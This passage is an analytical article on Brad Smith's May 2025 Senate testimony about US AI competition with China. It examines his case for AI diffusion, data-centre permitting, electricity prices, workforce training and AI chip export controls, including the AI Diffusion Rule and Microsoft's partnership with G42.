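# Brad Smith's May 2025 Senate testimony on winning the AI race

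## What was the hearing about, and what was Smith's main argument?

On 8 May 2025 the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing, "Winning the AI Race", on how the United States could stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, was one of four witnesses, all technology executives. He argued that the countries that adopt a technology like AI fastest and most widely gain the most from it, whoever invents it. He said the United States should therefore spread AI through its own economy and sell it to the rest of the world, while continuing to invest in invention.

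### The committee and the witnesses

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the hearing. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gives its purpose as examining how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. This stated purpose presupposed that removing them would help.

Cruz divided the AI supply chain into infrastructure, hardware and software, and said the witnesses represented all three. He didn't specify who represented which part, but three of the witnesses are easy to place. Michael Intrator runs CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from data centers holding more than 250,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Lisa Su runs AMD, which designs such chips. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which more than 500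 million people were using each week. Microsoft spans more than one part because it builds data centers, develops and hosts AI models, and sells applications such as its assistant, Copilot. The panel included no outside researcher, regulator or business customer.

In the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz opens by offering a choice between two models. The United States could repeat its light-touch handling of the internet in the 1990s, when Congress deregulated telecommunications and put a moratorium on new internet taxes, or it could adopt what he called the "command and control policies of Europe". He said that the American and European economies were nearly the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale. This is a loose argument for light regulation of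 software, because Cruz did not say how much of the gap came from shale, and oil and gas drilling does not depend on internet law. He promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox for AI, which usually lets companies test products under relaxed rules while a regulator monitors them.

Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to beat China, but she thought the government should do more. She asked for continued funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities. She also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards and measurement agency, to help settle technical standards for AI, like the shared protocols that had allowed the internet to grow quickly. She proposed a "tech NATO" of five leading democracies that would tell other countries which suppliers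 to trust. She thought President Trump's tariffs were making enemies of the countries such an alliance would need. Her account of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, repeats her warning that "Export controls are not a trade strategy" and that a president should not bring them out in trade negotiations.

In his opening remarks, Smith credited Senator Cruz with calling for innovation and faster adoption, and Senator Cantwell with urging support for universities and federal research agencies.

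### Smith's position and Microsoft's partners

Smith leads Microsoft's dealings with governments and reports to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. He told the committee that he had spent almost 32 years in the industry. He also brought up Microsoft's business ties himself, saying that the company gets "to work with all three of these leaders and their companies".

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Smith said that Copilot starts with OpenAI's models and that a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board decides whether a model is safe to release. Su spoke of AMD's "deep partnerships" with Microsoft and OpenAI. Intrator said that CoreWeave had founded an AI research and training center in New Jersey with Microsoft, Princeton University and the state's economic development authority. In his prepared statement, he valued CoreWeave's contract to supply OpenAI with computing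 power at nearly $12 billion.

Smith cited these ties to argue that policy should support every kind of company in the chain, saying "we are all in this together". But because the four companies on the panel depend on one another, their shared request for more data centers and easier exports is closer to one opinion from an interested party than to four independent ones.

### Three kinds of text

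Smith's testimony consists of a prepared statement, oral testimony and written answers to senators' follow-up questions. The prepared statement is the fullest and most orderly version of his case. His bluntest claims are in the oral testimony, which included a short opening speech and answers to senators' questions at the hearing. Senators had until 15 May to send further questions, and the witnesses had until 29 May to reply. Nine senators sent questions to Smith.

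Smith described AI's effect on jobs differently in his spoken testimony and his written answers. Speaking to the committee, he asked whether the industry was building machines to outperform people in their jobs or to help them find better ones, and answered that it was "indisputably" the second. In his written answers to Cantwell and to Senator Todd Young of Indiana, he said that AI would "disrupt the economy and displace some jobs", though he expected new opportunities to outweigh the losses. The wording in the written answers comes from Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), an essay Smith had published in January, which also contained the three-part program he brought to the Senate.

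### From electricity to AI

In his prepared statement, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) argued that the countries that benefit most from technologies like AI are those where diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, goes fastest and furthest. These are "not necessarily the countries where the technology is invented". He classed AI as a general-purpose technology, one that changes almost every part of an economy, as electricity did. Most inventions are single-purpose tools, such as smoke detectors and lawn mowers. He drew his conclusion from three industrial revolutions. Ironworking drove the first, in Britain, from the 1700s. In the 1800s the United States overtook Britain by using electricity and machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely, more broadly than any other country. Computer chips and software drove the third, over the past 50 years.

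Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If a technology makes any workplace that adopts it 20 percent more productive, a country where a tenth of the economy uses it gains about 2 percent, and a country where half the economy does gains about 10 percent. To close that gap through invention alone, the slower adopter would need a version five times as useful and would have to keep it from everyone else. So the argument holds as long as other countries can get technology nearly as good as the leader's, but it weakens if one country builds far better AI and keeps it to itself. The examples of ironworking and electricity offer little guidance on that case.

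Smith used electricity to show that invention does not bring adoption by itself. He dated Thomas Edison's light bulb to 1878 (histories usually give 1879 for his first long-burning lamp). People who have the choice prefer electric light to candles, yet more than 700 million still have no electricity at home. "Diffusion requires not only great technology, but sound economics," Smith wrote. He said the economics start with skills, and that in each industrial revolution the winning country trained its people the most quickly and broadly. The electricity example does not really support this point about skills, because people without power mostly lack a grid connection or the money to pay for one, which training would not provide.

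Smith said that other things have to exist around an invention before people can use it. Lighting a city, for example, took power plants, fuel, a grid, standard circuits and appliances. He called this a tech stack, the industry's phrase for a set of technologies that people use together, and described AI as a stack of three layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Smith's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Land, electricity, network connections, chips, cooling and data centers | Microsoft's capital spending of more than $80 billion in the fiscal year, over half of it in the United States |
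| Platform | AI models, the data they draw on, and services for building applications | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Microsoft |
| Applications | The software and devices that people use | ChatGPT and Copilot; tools for drug discovery, lesson preparation and tax filing |

(The caption to the diagram in Microsoft's online copy, Smith's *Winning the AI race*, lists data as a fourth category. His text places it in the platform layer.)

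Each layer creates demand for the others, in what Smith called a flywheel. Developers need data centers to train and run models, and they need models to build applications. When customers adopt the applications, the market grows, which attracts investment in more data centers.

A company can decide to build a data center, but it cannot ensure that hospitals and factories will find the resulting software worth buying. If they don't, growth slows and the data centers stand partly idle. Smith therefore has good reason to treat adoption as a separate task. Microsoft also has a stake in almost any policy that follows, because it sells products at all three layers of the AI stack. Smith described that position as a "unique opportunity – and responsibility" to support the companies around it.

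Smith gave Congress three priorities. The first was to win the innovation race, which he said requires data centers, electricity, skilled tradespeople, basic research and access to public data. The second was to spread the use of AI in the United States, above all by teaching people to use it. The third was to export AI to "allies and friends", under controls that protect national security without making foreign customers doubt their supply. In his oral statement, he argued for looking abroad because only about 4.5 percent of the world's people live in the United States.

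Smith put more emphasis on exports once the questions began. When Cruz asked who was winning, Smith replied that the United States had a lead in a close race, and that the "number-one factor" in the outcome would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. He had earlier used the industrial revolutions to argue that a country gains by using a technology widely, which is a different claim from saying that it wins by supplying the technology widely to others.

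### Does the history hold up?

The historical part of the case closely follows the work of Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University and the author of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Smith interviewed Ding on his podcast, Tools and Weapons, in the episode *Jeffrey Ding*, and called the book probably the most important one about technology published that year. He said he had picked up his son's copy by chance, and Microsoft went on to buy 600 more, starting with one for Nadella.

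The overlap is clearest in the January essay, where Microsoft explained that ironworking spread in Britain through technical associations and apprenticeships, that machine tooling spread in the United States because land-grant colleges trained more mechanical engineers, and that computing spread through new university departments of computer science. Ding uses the same three technologies and gives the same explanations for the two American cases. Smith almost certainly drew on Ding, though the essay does not name him and Smith credits only "economists" and "history" in the historical passages of his Senate statement.

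Ding disputes the view that a great power rises by dominating the most exciting new industry of its day. On Tools and Weapons, he described three periods in which, he argued, a less glamorous technology was decisive. Between 1760 and 1840, cotton textiles grew fastest, but he credits gradual improvements in iron machinery with mechanizing British industry as a whole. Between 1870 and 1914, American machine tools made interchangeable parts possible, so the owner of a broken bicycle could replace just one piece, and the method spread through manufacturing. From the 1960s to 2000, Japan did very well in consumer electronics, and many prominent scholars expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

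Ding's explanation is education, specifically the number of ordinary engineers who can apply a technology in their own industry. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained enough, but Ding compared curricula and found that German schools gave very little time to practical work in the laboratory and workshop, while American schools gave much more. This is useful evidence that the training differed, but weaker evidence that training decided which economy grew faster, because the United States also had a huge domestic market, abundant resources and, as Ding says of the computer era, an ability to attract skilled people from abroad.

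There are other reasons to doubt the theory and Smith's use of it. Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and historians can identify the decisive technology of each one only in hindsight. Causation may also run the other way, because rich countries can afford to adopt new technology sooner. Smith's examples also rarely separate inventing from adopting. Edison was American, and American companies did much to both invent the microchip and put it to use. The clearest case of one country overtaking another is America's rise past Britain, which Ding credits mainly to machine tools. Smith gave them much less attention in the Senate than he gave the light bulb.

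None of this refutes the modest claim that a country which invents AI but uses it poorly will waste much of the benefit. Ding grants "some credence" to the usual focus on leading-edge innovation. He said that when he presents his theory in Washington, people commonly reply that the country can pursue innovation and diffusion at once. He answers that political attention, money and talent are limited, that innovation already takes most of them, and that the two aims sometimes conflict. For instance, China's drive for a self-reliant technology industry is likely to slow its adoption of AI by narrowing the choice of suppliers. Smith asked Congress for both innovation and diffusion and did not rank them.

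Smith and Ding disagree most clearly over exports. Ding told Smith that a country trying to adopt a technology quickly "shouldn't be that concerned about who is supplying the technology". Smith had made a similar point a few minutes earlier, saying that a country need not make its own chips as long as it has a secure source of them. By that reasoning, a foreign factory that becomes more productive with AI gains about as much from a Chinese system as from an American one, and most of the benefit goes to the country where the factory is. Ding's history therefore supports Smith's call to spread AI through the American economy, but it gives little support to his claim that foreign adoption will decide the race. Smith based that claim on a separate argument that the first technology supplier to win a country's customers is very hard to replace.

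## What did he ask Congress to do about infrastructure and workers?

Smith asked for faster federal permits, a stronger electricity grid, more electricians, broad AI training and more money for basic research. When senators questioned him, he also argued for easier immigration for skilled workers. He did not ask for public money to build data centers, or for a law on who should pay for their electricity.

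### Permits

Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in the fiscal year of the hearing, which ended in June 2025. Its capital spending of all kinds was about $88 billion that year, and the pace then rose, reaching about $72 billion in the next six months.

In his prepared statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Smith asked the government to set reliable timelines for permit decisions, standardize the process and put one lead agency in charge of moving each project's permits along. He wrote that the economy relies on "50-year-old infrastructure" that cannot meet rising demand from AI, factories returning to the US and electrification. Several agencies often review the same project, he said, and the reviews can take years. He also suggested that the agencies use AI to work faster.

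Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Smith what federal policy should focus on. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Smith said that Microsoft had 872 permit applications in more than 40 countries when he last checked, and that its biggest permitting problem in the United States was a federal wetlands permit. Builders need this permit from the Army Corps of Engineers before they fill in protected wetlands or streams. Smith said that state and local permits typically took six to nine months, while the wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months.

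Suppose Microsoft applies for its state, local and wetlands permits on the same day. If the state and local permits take nine months and the wetlands permit takes 18, the wetlands permit delays construction by nine months. If the state and local permits take six months and the wetlands permit takes 24, the delay is 18 months. A faster wetlands permit could therefore save nine to 18 months, but only where everything else is ready. It would save no time at a site that has to wait three years for a grid connection.

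The main changes since then have come from the executive branch. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*, the order directed the Army, among other things, to consider a nationwide wetlands permit for large data center projects, and the Defense Department to find sites on military bases that developers could lease. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, notes that a federal permitting official may also designate projects for tracking on a public dashboard. The dashboard offers some of the transparency Smith wanted, though a public schedule is weaker than a binding deadline.

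The wetlands rules changed in January 2026, when the Army Corps of Engineers renewed its nationwide permits for five years. The Corps decides individual permits case by case, while a nationwide permit gives standing permission to any activity that fits its description, according to Mitchell Williams' *Nationwide Permits/Clean Water Act* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026) says data centers are now explicitly eligible for nationwide permits. The environmental group NRDC argues in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* that this "new shortcut" lets builders destroy protected waters with minimal oversight.

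Sidley Austin, another law firm, calls the overall changes modest in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026). The nationwide permit for commercial developments covers the loss of no more than half an acre of wetland or stream, so a large campus on wet ground can still need an individual permit. The change probably helps Microsoft most on sites where it can build around the water.

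### How much electricity?

Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio complained that most new American power plants were wind and solar. Smith replied that the country needed a variety of sources and that his industry would account for only 15 percent of the additional electricity the country would need.

That share looks low compared with figures in the prepared statement of Michael Intrator of CoreWeave. He cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that found data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. If total consumption grew by 15 percent over those five years, data centers would account for 22 to 63 percent of the growth. Smith did not say what period his figure covered, but it is more plausible over several decades, as electric cars and heating add to demand.

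Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked how much energy Microsoft had used to train new models in the past year. Smith replied in writing that the company could not yet separate AI's energy use from that of ordinary cloud services because the two shared sites.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether Smith supported President Trump's efforts to expand coal power for AI. Smith wrote that the president's orders highlighted the urgency of meeting demand, but that "we do not see a business case for expanded use of coal" to supply Microsoft's data centers. He cited reliability, cost and the company's pledge to be carbon negative (removing more carbon than it emits) by 2030. He did not rule out fossil fuels in general, adding that the country would sometimes need to build "other options" in the near term.

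By then, Microsoft had signed contracts to add 34 gigawatts of renewable capacity worldwide and had agreed to buy power from a fusion plant that Helion Energy was developing. It also had backup generators at all its data center sites. Most such generators burn diesel, and Smith said each ran for no more than a few hours a year.

### Who pays for it?

Smith's best example of protecting other customers came from southeastern Wisconsin, where a new Microsoft site was to become the state's largest industrial user of electricity, at roughly 400 megawatts. He told Senator John Curtis of Utah that Microsoft had helped the local utility expand its generation. Microsoft then asked the state's utility commission to raise its own rate so that it, rather than its neighbors, would pay for the grid improvements.

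Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania also asked Smith to commit that Microsoft's power deal at Three Mile Island would not raise electricity prices for Pennsylvania families. Constellation, which owns the plant's undamaged reactor, plans to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center and sell the power to Microsoft. Smith answered with two principles, that Microsoft would add as much electricity to the grid as it used and that it would manage its projects so that its activity "does not raise the price of electricity to the community". He said a company that made its neighbors pay more would quickly become unwelcome.

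Fetterman took this as a commitment and asked Smith to repeat it in writing. Smith wrote that the contract would add 835 megawatts to the region, that Microsoft was guaranteeing a customer for the power, and that the company was "fully responsible for the costs of the energy and capacity from this facility". He did not repeat that household rates would stay the same. He was similarly narrow in his written replies to Schatz and Markey, saying that Microsoft would pay for the grid improvements "required to serve our site".

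A company can pay its own costs in full and still raise other people's bills. Pennsylvania belongs to PJM, a regional electricity market covering all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Suppose existing plants there can meet demand at $40 per megawatt-hour. If a new data center requires power from a plant that costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run, the market price rises to $50 for everyone. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year could eventually pay $100 more. Smith's promise to add supply addresses this problem, as long as the new supply arrives when the new demand does.

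Evidence suggests the problem is real in PJM. The region pays power plants in advance to be available during peak demand, and its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and forecast data center demand had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of one annual auction. The evidence is less clear nationally. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states with faster growth in demand tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. New demand can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity but raise them where it does not. Fetterman had good reason to press the point because PJM has been short of capacity.

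The Crane plant should help once it is running. Constellation closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money, and the trade publication Utility Dive reports that Microsoft agreed to buy all its energy and capacity for 20 years. Restarting the plant adds to the electricity supply, which a contract with a plant already in operation would not have done.

Crane's connection to the grid has been less certain. A PJM analysis suggested that the plant might have to wait until 2031, but Constellation kept its target of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026). Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission let Constellation transfer grid rights to Crane from one of its gas- and oil-fired plants. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for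 Crane Clean Energy Center project* puts the transfer at 760 megawatts. If the older plant closes as a result, the region will gain much less than 835 megawatts overall.

Smith returned to the broader promise in January 2026, when Microsoft pledged in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* to "pay our way" so that its data centers would not increase local electricity prices. Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers* quotes Smith as calling it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" for such a profitable industry to ask the public to pay the added cost. He attributed the recent rise in rates to inflation, supply chain problems and overdue grid upgrades, but acknowledged that AI is using more power.

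Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) found it unclear how Microsoft would keep that promise. Microsoft's May handout, *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026), lists rates "high enough to cover our electricity costs" among the methods. Such rates would protect households from paying for Microsoft's power lines, but would not by themselves stop a regional market price from rising.

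### Electricians

When Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana asked each witness for five words on what the government should provide, Smith's answer began with "More electricians". He had written that a national shortage of people was perhaps the biggest single challenge in expanding data centers. Microsoft estimated that the United States would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade to meet all of its growing electricity needs, not just those of data centers.

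An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so apprentices who began in 2025 could do little to relieve the immediate shortage. Smith suggested directing current apprenticeship funds to regions with large AI projects, expanding existing training centers, and bringing back high school shop classes. In his written answers, he also asked Congress to renew the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training.

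Smith called these good jobs that would provide long careers. That is plausible for electricians, who can move on to the next project, but their long careers are little evidence of what a town gains from a data center. He acknowledged to Fetterman that data centers provide many jobs during construction and fewer afterwards.

### AI training and the Texas pilot

Smith called for a national effort on AI skills and said Microsoft was on a path to train 2.5 million Americans in the basics in 2025. Its partners included the American Federation of Teachers union, which was to help train 10,000 of its members, and the National FFA Organization, which was to help agriculture teachers in every state. If all 2.5 million were workers, they would make up about 1.5 percent of the American labor force. Smith did not say how much instruction a person needed to count as trained.

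In July 2025 Microsoft set a larger goal of helping 20 million people around the world earn AI credentials within two years. Such counts measure how many people took part, but not how many learned something useful or used it at work.

The prepared statement's one piece of evidence about AI use at work is a six-week pilot of an AI assistant run by Microsoft and the Texas Department of Transportation. Smith said that 97 percent of participants used the assistant, 68 percent made it part of their daily work, and participants reported saving an average of 12 hours a week on routine tasks.

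Twelve hours is 30 percent of a 40-hour week. If the saving were real and lasting, the same staff could do about 43 percent more work in the same time, and the department should see an increase in the plans it reviews or the requests it answers. Smith cited no records of such an increase. People are poor at estimating how long a task would have taken without a tool, and they may forget the time they spend correcting its output. Smith mentioned no comparison group, and six weeks is too short to show whether enthusiasm lasts. A better test would be to give the assistant to a random half of the staff for several months, then compare how much work each half finished and how many mistakes it made. The pilot is useful evidence that public employees will use an AI assistant when they have one, but it does not establish a 30 percent gain.

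### Jobs

Smith acknowledged in his written testimony that AI would displace some jobs, but he did not estimate how many. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan recalled Sam Altman telling him a year earlier that AI could eliminate upwards of 70 percent of jobs. Smith was more hopeful, citing a report from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, on businesses that used AI and were expanding their workforces. This does not show that AI created the jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to buy new technology.

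On 13 May 2025, five days after the hearing, Microsoft announced that it would cut about 6,000 jobs, nearly 3 percent of its staff. It announced about 9,000 more cuts in July. Smith finished his written answers after the May announcement, since they mention a Microsoft conference held the following week. Schatz had asked how the company was using automation "without leaving workers behind". Smith replied that Microsoft designed its tools to help people achieve more, invested in training, and encouraged employees to experiment with Copilot, but he did not mention the layoffs.

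The timing does not prove that AI replaced those workers. Microsoft said that one aim of the May cuts was to reduce layers of management, and its heavy spending on data centers gave it a reason to save on salaries regardless of what AI could do. Still, Schatz had asked about Microsoft's own workers, so Smith's answer was incomplete without the 6,000 job cuts.

### Research and immigration

Smith asked Congress for more money for basic research, especially through the National Science Foundation. He argued that companies pay for most product development, but university scientists do most of the leading basic research, often with federal grants, and publish their findings. He also wanted the government to make more of its data available for training AI. In his written answers, he proposed a national campaign to digitize non-sensitive material held by institutions such as the Library of Congress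 and the Smithsonian.

Smith was more direct about budget cuts in writing than at the hearing. After Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois attacked the administration's plans for the national laboratories, he said only that the country should never take its research system for granted. He later wrote to Senator Todd Young of Indiana that cuts to basic research risked "delaying or even derailing" American progress in AI. Less than a week before the hearing, the administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut, but while Smith had asked for an increase, the agency received about $8.75 billion for 2026, slightly less than the year before.

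Smith raised immigration in his answers to senators, not in his prepared statement. When Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska asked about American investment in Chinese AI, Smith said America's greatest advantage over 50 years had been bringing in the world's best people and giving them access to venture capital. In a written answer to Senator Maria Cantwell, he described long delays and constant uncertainty over visas and green cards. He asked for fast, reliable routes for highly skilled people, especially graduates of American universities, and insisted that this was not about replacing American workers. In September 2025, President Trump instead imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, when the worker is outside the country.

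## How did he think the United States should compete with China?

Smith wanted the United States to outsell China, with American companies supplying AI to as many countries as possible. He favored security rules for the data centers they built abroad, but no limits on how many chips a country could buy.

### The other 78 percent

Smith judged the race by how widely other countries adopted each side's AI technology. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, he said that 18 percent of the world's people live in China, 4 percent in the United States and 78 percent "somewhere else". He expected network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, to decide which country won over that 78 percent. Lisa Su of AMD described how wider adoption attracts more developers, whose work improves the technology and extends the leader's advantage.

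Population is a rough measure of this market. The 78 percent of people who live outside the United States and China produce less than 60 percent of the world's economic output, and probably account for an even smaller share of spending on AI.

It is also unclear what counts as adoption. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked Sam Altman whether a country that built on American infrastructure would then use American applications. Altman said that it probably made this "marginally more likely", but Smith's argument depends on a stronger link. Suppose a bank in Indonesia runs a Chinese model on American chips in a Microsoft data center. Microsoft and the chipmaker earn money and the Chinese developer gains a user, so it is unclear which country has won by Smith's test.

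RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* supports Smith's emphasis on adoption. It argues that national security specialists wrongly picture a sprint to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, when the real contest is a marathon to get AI widely used. Smith was less categorical, calling the race "both a sprint and a marathon".

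### Is AI like Huawei's telecom networks?

Smith's main evidence that a country's first supplier is hard to replace was Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. In his prepared statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote that Western companies such as Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia had defined the early international standards. Huawei then invested in its own products, the Chinese government subsidized their sale, and many countries came to rely on them for their networks. By 2020 the first Trump administration was dealing with the security risks of Huawei's 5G equipment. Smith saw "early signs" of the same strategy in AI. He said China was offering developing countries subsidized access to scarce chips and promising to build local data centers, but he named no country that had accepted.

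At the hearing, Smith said the lesson was that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant". The history doesn't fit that lesson well, because the Western companies got there first and Huawei supplanted them. It better supports the conclusion that a good product at a subsidized price can beat an established one.

Huawei's equipment did prove hard to remove, because phone companies have to replace hardware tower by tower and the new equipment has to work with whatever remains. Congress has provided about $5 billion to help mostly small American carriers replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer.

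AI data centers create some of the same dependence. An operator that moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's has to adapt a lot of software and train staff on new tools. But operators replace AI chips after several years anyway, which gives a rival supplier another chance. Models are easier to change. A developer can often switch an application to a different model with a few lines of code, though the application needs testing again.

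Smith himself made a similar point when Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked about customers becoming locked in to one AI vendor. He replied in writing that the AI ecosystem was "open, evolving, and increasingly decentralized". Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, offered models from many developers, and customers could run them in Azure, on their own computers or across several clouds. If so, a country that starts with Chinese AI can switch more easily than one that bought a Huawei network. But Smith told another senator that customers would probably stay. The two claims are not quite contradictory, since a customer who switches models within Azure still depends on Azure.

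China also probably had few AI chips to export. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) reported that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers outside China with its own advanced AI chips. China was still stockpiling and smuggling Western chips for its own use. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. Smith's warning about Chinese data centers was therefore mainly about the future, though Chinese models were already spreading because anyone could download them.

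### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

Smith most wanted to change the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It controlled exports of advanced AI chips and of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. The controls on weights had little immediate effect because no existing model reached the threshold and the rule exempted models whose weights were public. For chips, the rule sorted countries into three tiers.

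| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Two | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that under an agreement with the United States |
| Three | Adversaries, including China and Russia | Effectively none, as before |

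Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120, the figure Smith used. The caps applied to total processing performance, so a country buying faster chips would reach its limit with fewer of them.

Companies could avoid the country caps by obtaining their own authorization. Chips sent to an authorized company did not count toward the receiving country's cap, according to the official guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). To qualify, a company had to meet the qualitative standards for cybersecurity, ownership, staff and supply chains, including FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security.

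Large American cloud companies could apply for a universal authorization, which covered most countries. Winter-Levy explains that a company with this authorization had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside Tier One countries and no more than 7 percent in any single Tier Two country. A company with the equivalent of a million chips could put up to 70,000 in the UAE, more than the UAE's basic national cap. Companies based in Tier Two could apply for a separate national authorization.

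In his prepared statement, Smith asked the Trump administration to eliminate the quantitative caps and keep the qualitative standards. In a less sweeping written answer to Cantwell, he objected to the tiers and to certain quantitative limits "absent a universal license". He did not explain the phrase, but it probably refers to the universal authorization, for which Microsoft was an obvious candidate. If so, Microsoft could have accepted some of the limits as long as it had its own license. A Polish or Indian company without one would still have faced the national cap.

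### The argument over caps

The caps addressed the risk that a host government would seize a data center or move closer to China, which security measures can't prevent even if they protect the chips from theft. Winter-Levy writes that US officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the ability to develop the most capable systems.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, says officials feared that such systems could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could enable powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* adds a commercial reason for limits. Cloud companies build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and some of those places are hard to keep out of Beijing's reach.

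According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, restricting chips everywhere and then granting exemptions also gave the bureau leverage to press data center operators to track and report where their chips went. But Rhodium Group criticizes the design because the caps and ratios sometimes defied market logic and the tiers split the European Union's internal market. Almost two dozen NATO members were in Tier Two.

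Smith's best argument was about planning. He asked Senator Kim how a country could rely on American suppliers for critical infrastructure if it was not confident they could meet its needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its three-year roadmap provided predictability, but it declined to set allocations for later years. A government planning a data center meant to last 20 years would not know whether it could buy replacement chips. However, few countries were planning anything close to 50,000 advanced chips, so for most of them the cap was more a worrying signal than a practical obstacle.

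When Cruz asked what should replace the rule, Smith said the United States should allow even its most advanced chips to go to data centers abroad, as long as a trusted company ran them. The company would have to meet physical and cybersecurity standards, prevent anyone from diverting the chips, keep out the Chinese military, and block certain uses, such as designing a biological or nuclear weapon.

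The last condition is the hardest to enforce. An operator can count its chips and check its customers' identities, but it may not see what a model is doing when a customer rents raw computing power to run its own. Officials already suspected that Chinese institutions were renting chips through foreign cloud services or using shell companies to build data centers.

The other witnesses also welcomed the end of the rule and accepted that some restrictions should remain. Su wanted simple rules that were easy to follow and enforce. She warned that countries eager for AI would choose whatever was available if American technology was hard to get. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave put national security first and complained that the industry had been given too little say. Altman favored "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", but he wanted OpenAI to train its models and build its largest data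 centers in the United States. Data centers abroad would run the finished models. The rule's limits on companies were meant to achieve something close to this.

Nobody on the panel defended the caps, but they had supporters elsewhere. Winter-Levy notes that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*.

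### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft had a great deal at stake. It was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries, and one of its closest foreign partners was G42, a technology company in the UAE whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Smith joined G42's board. Microsoft was also working with the investment firm BlackRock and the Emirati fund MGX to raise up to $100 billion for AI infrastructure and supply chains.

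Smith presented G42 as a model of international partnership. Its case is also good evidence of the leverage that the rule was meant to provide. The United States had required a license for chip exports to the UAE since 2023. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia's chips. It would have had less reason to do so if it could have bought the chips without a license.

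The case supports Smith on another point, because the license set security conditions and an American company was there to supervise them. His preferred policy would have made such arrangements routine. It would also have favored Microsoft, which can afford to meet demanding security standards and already has data centers around the world.

### DeepSeek's app and its model

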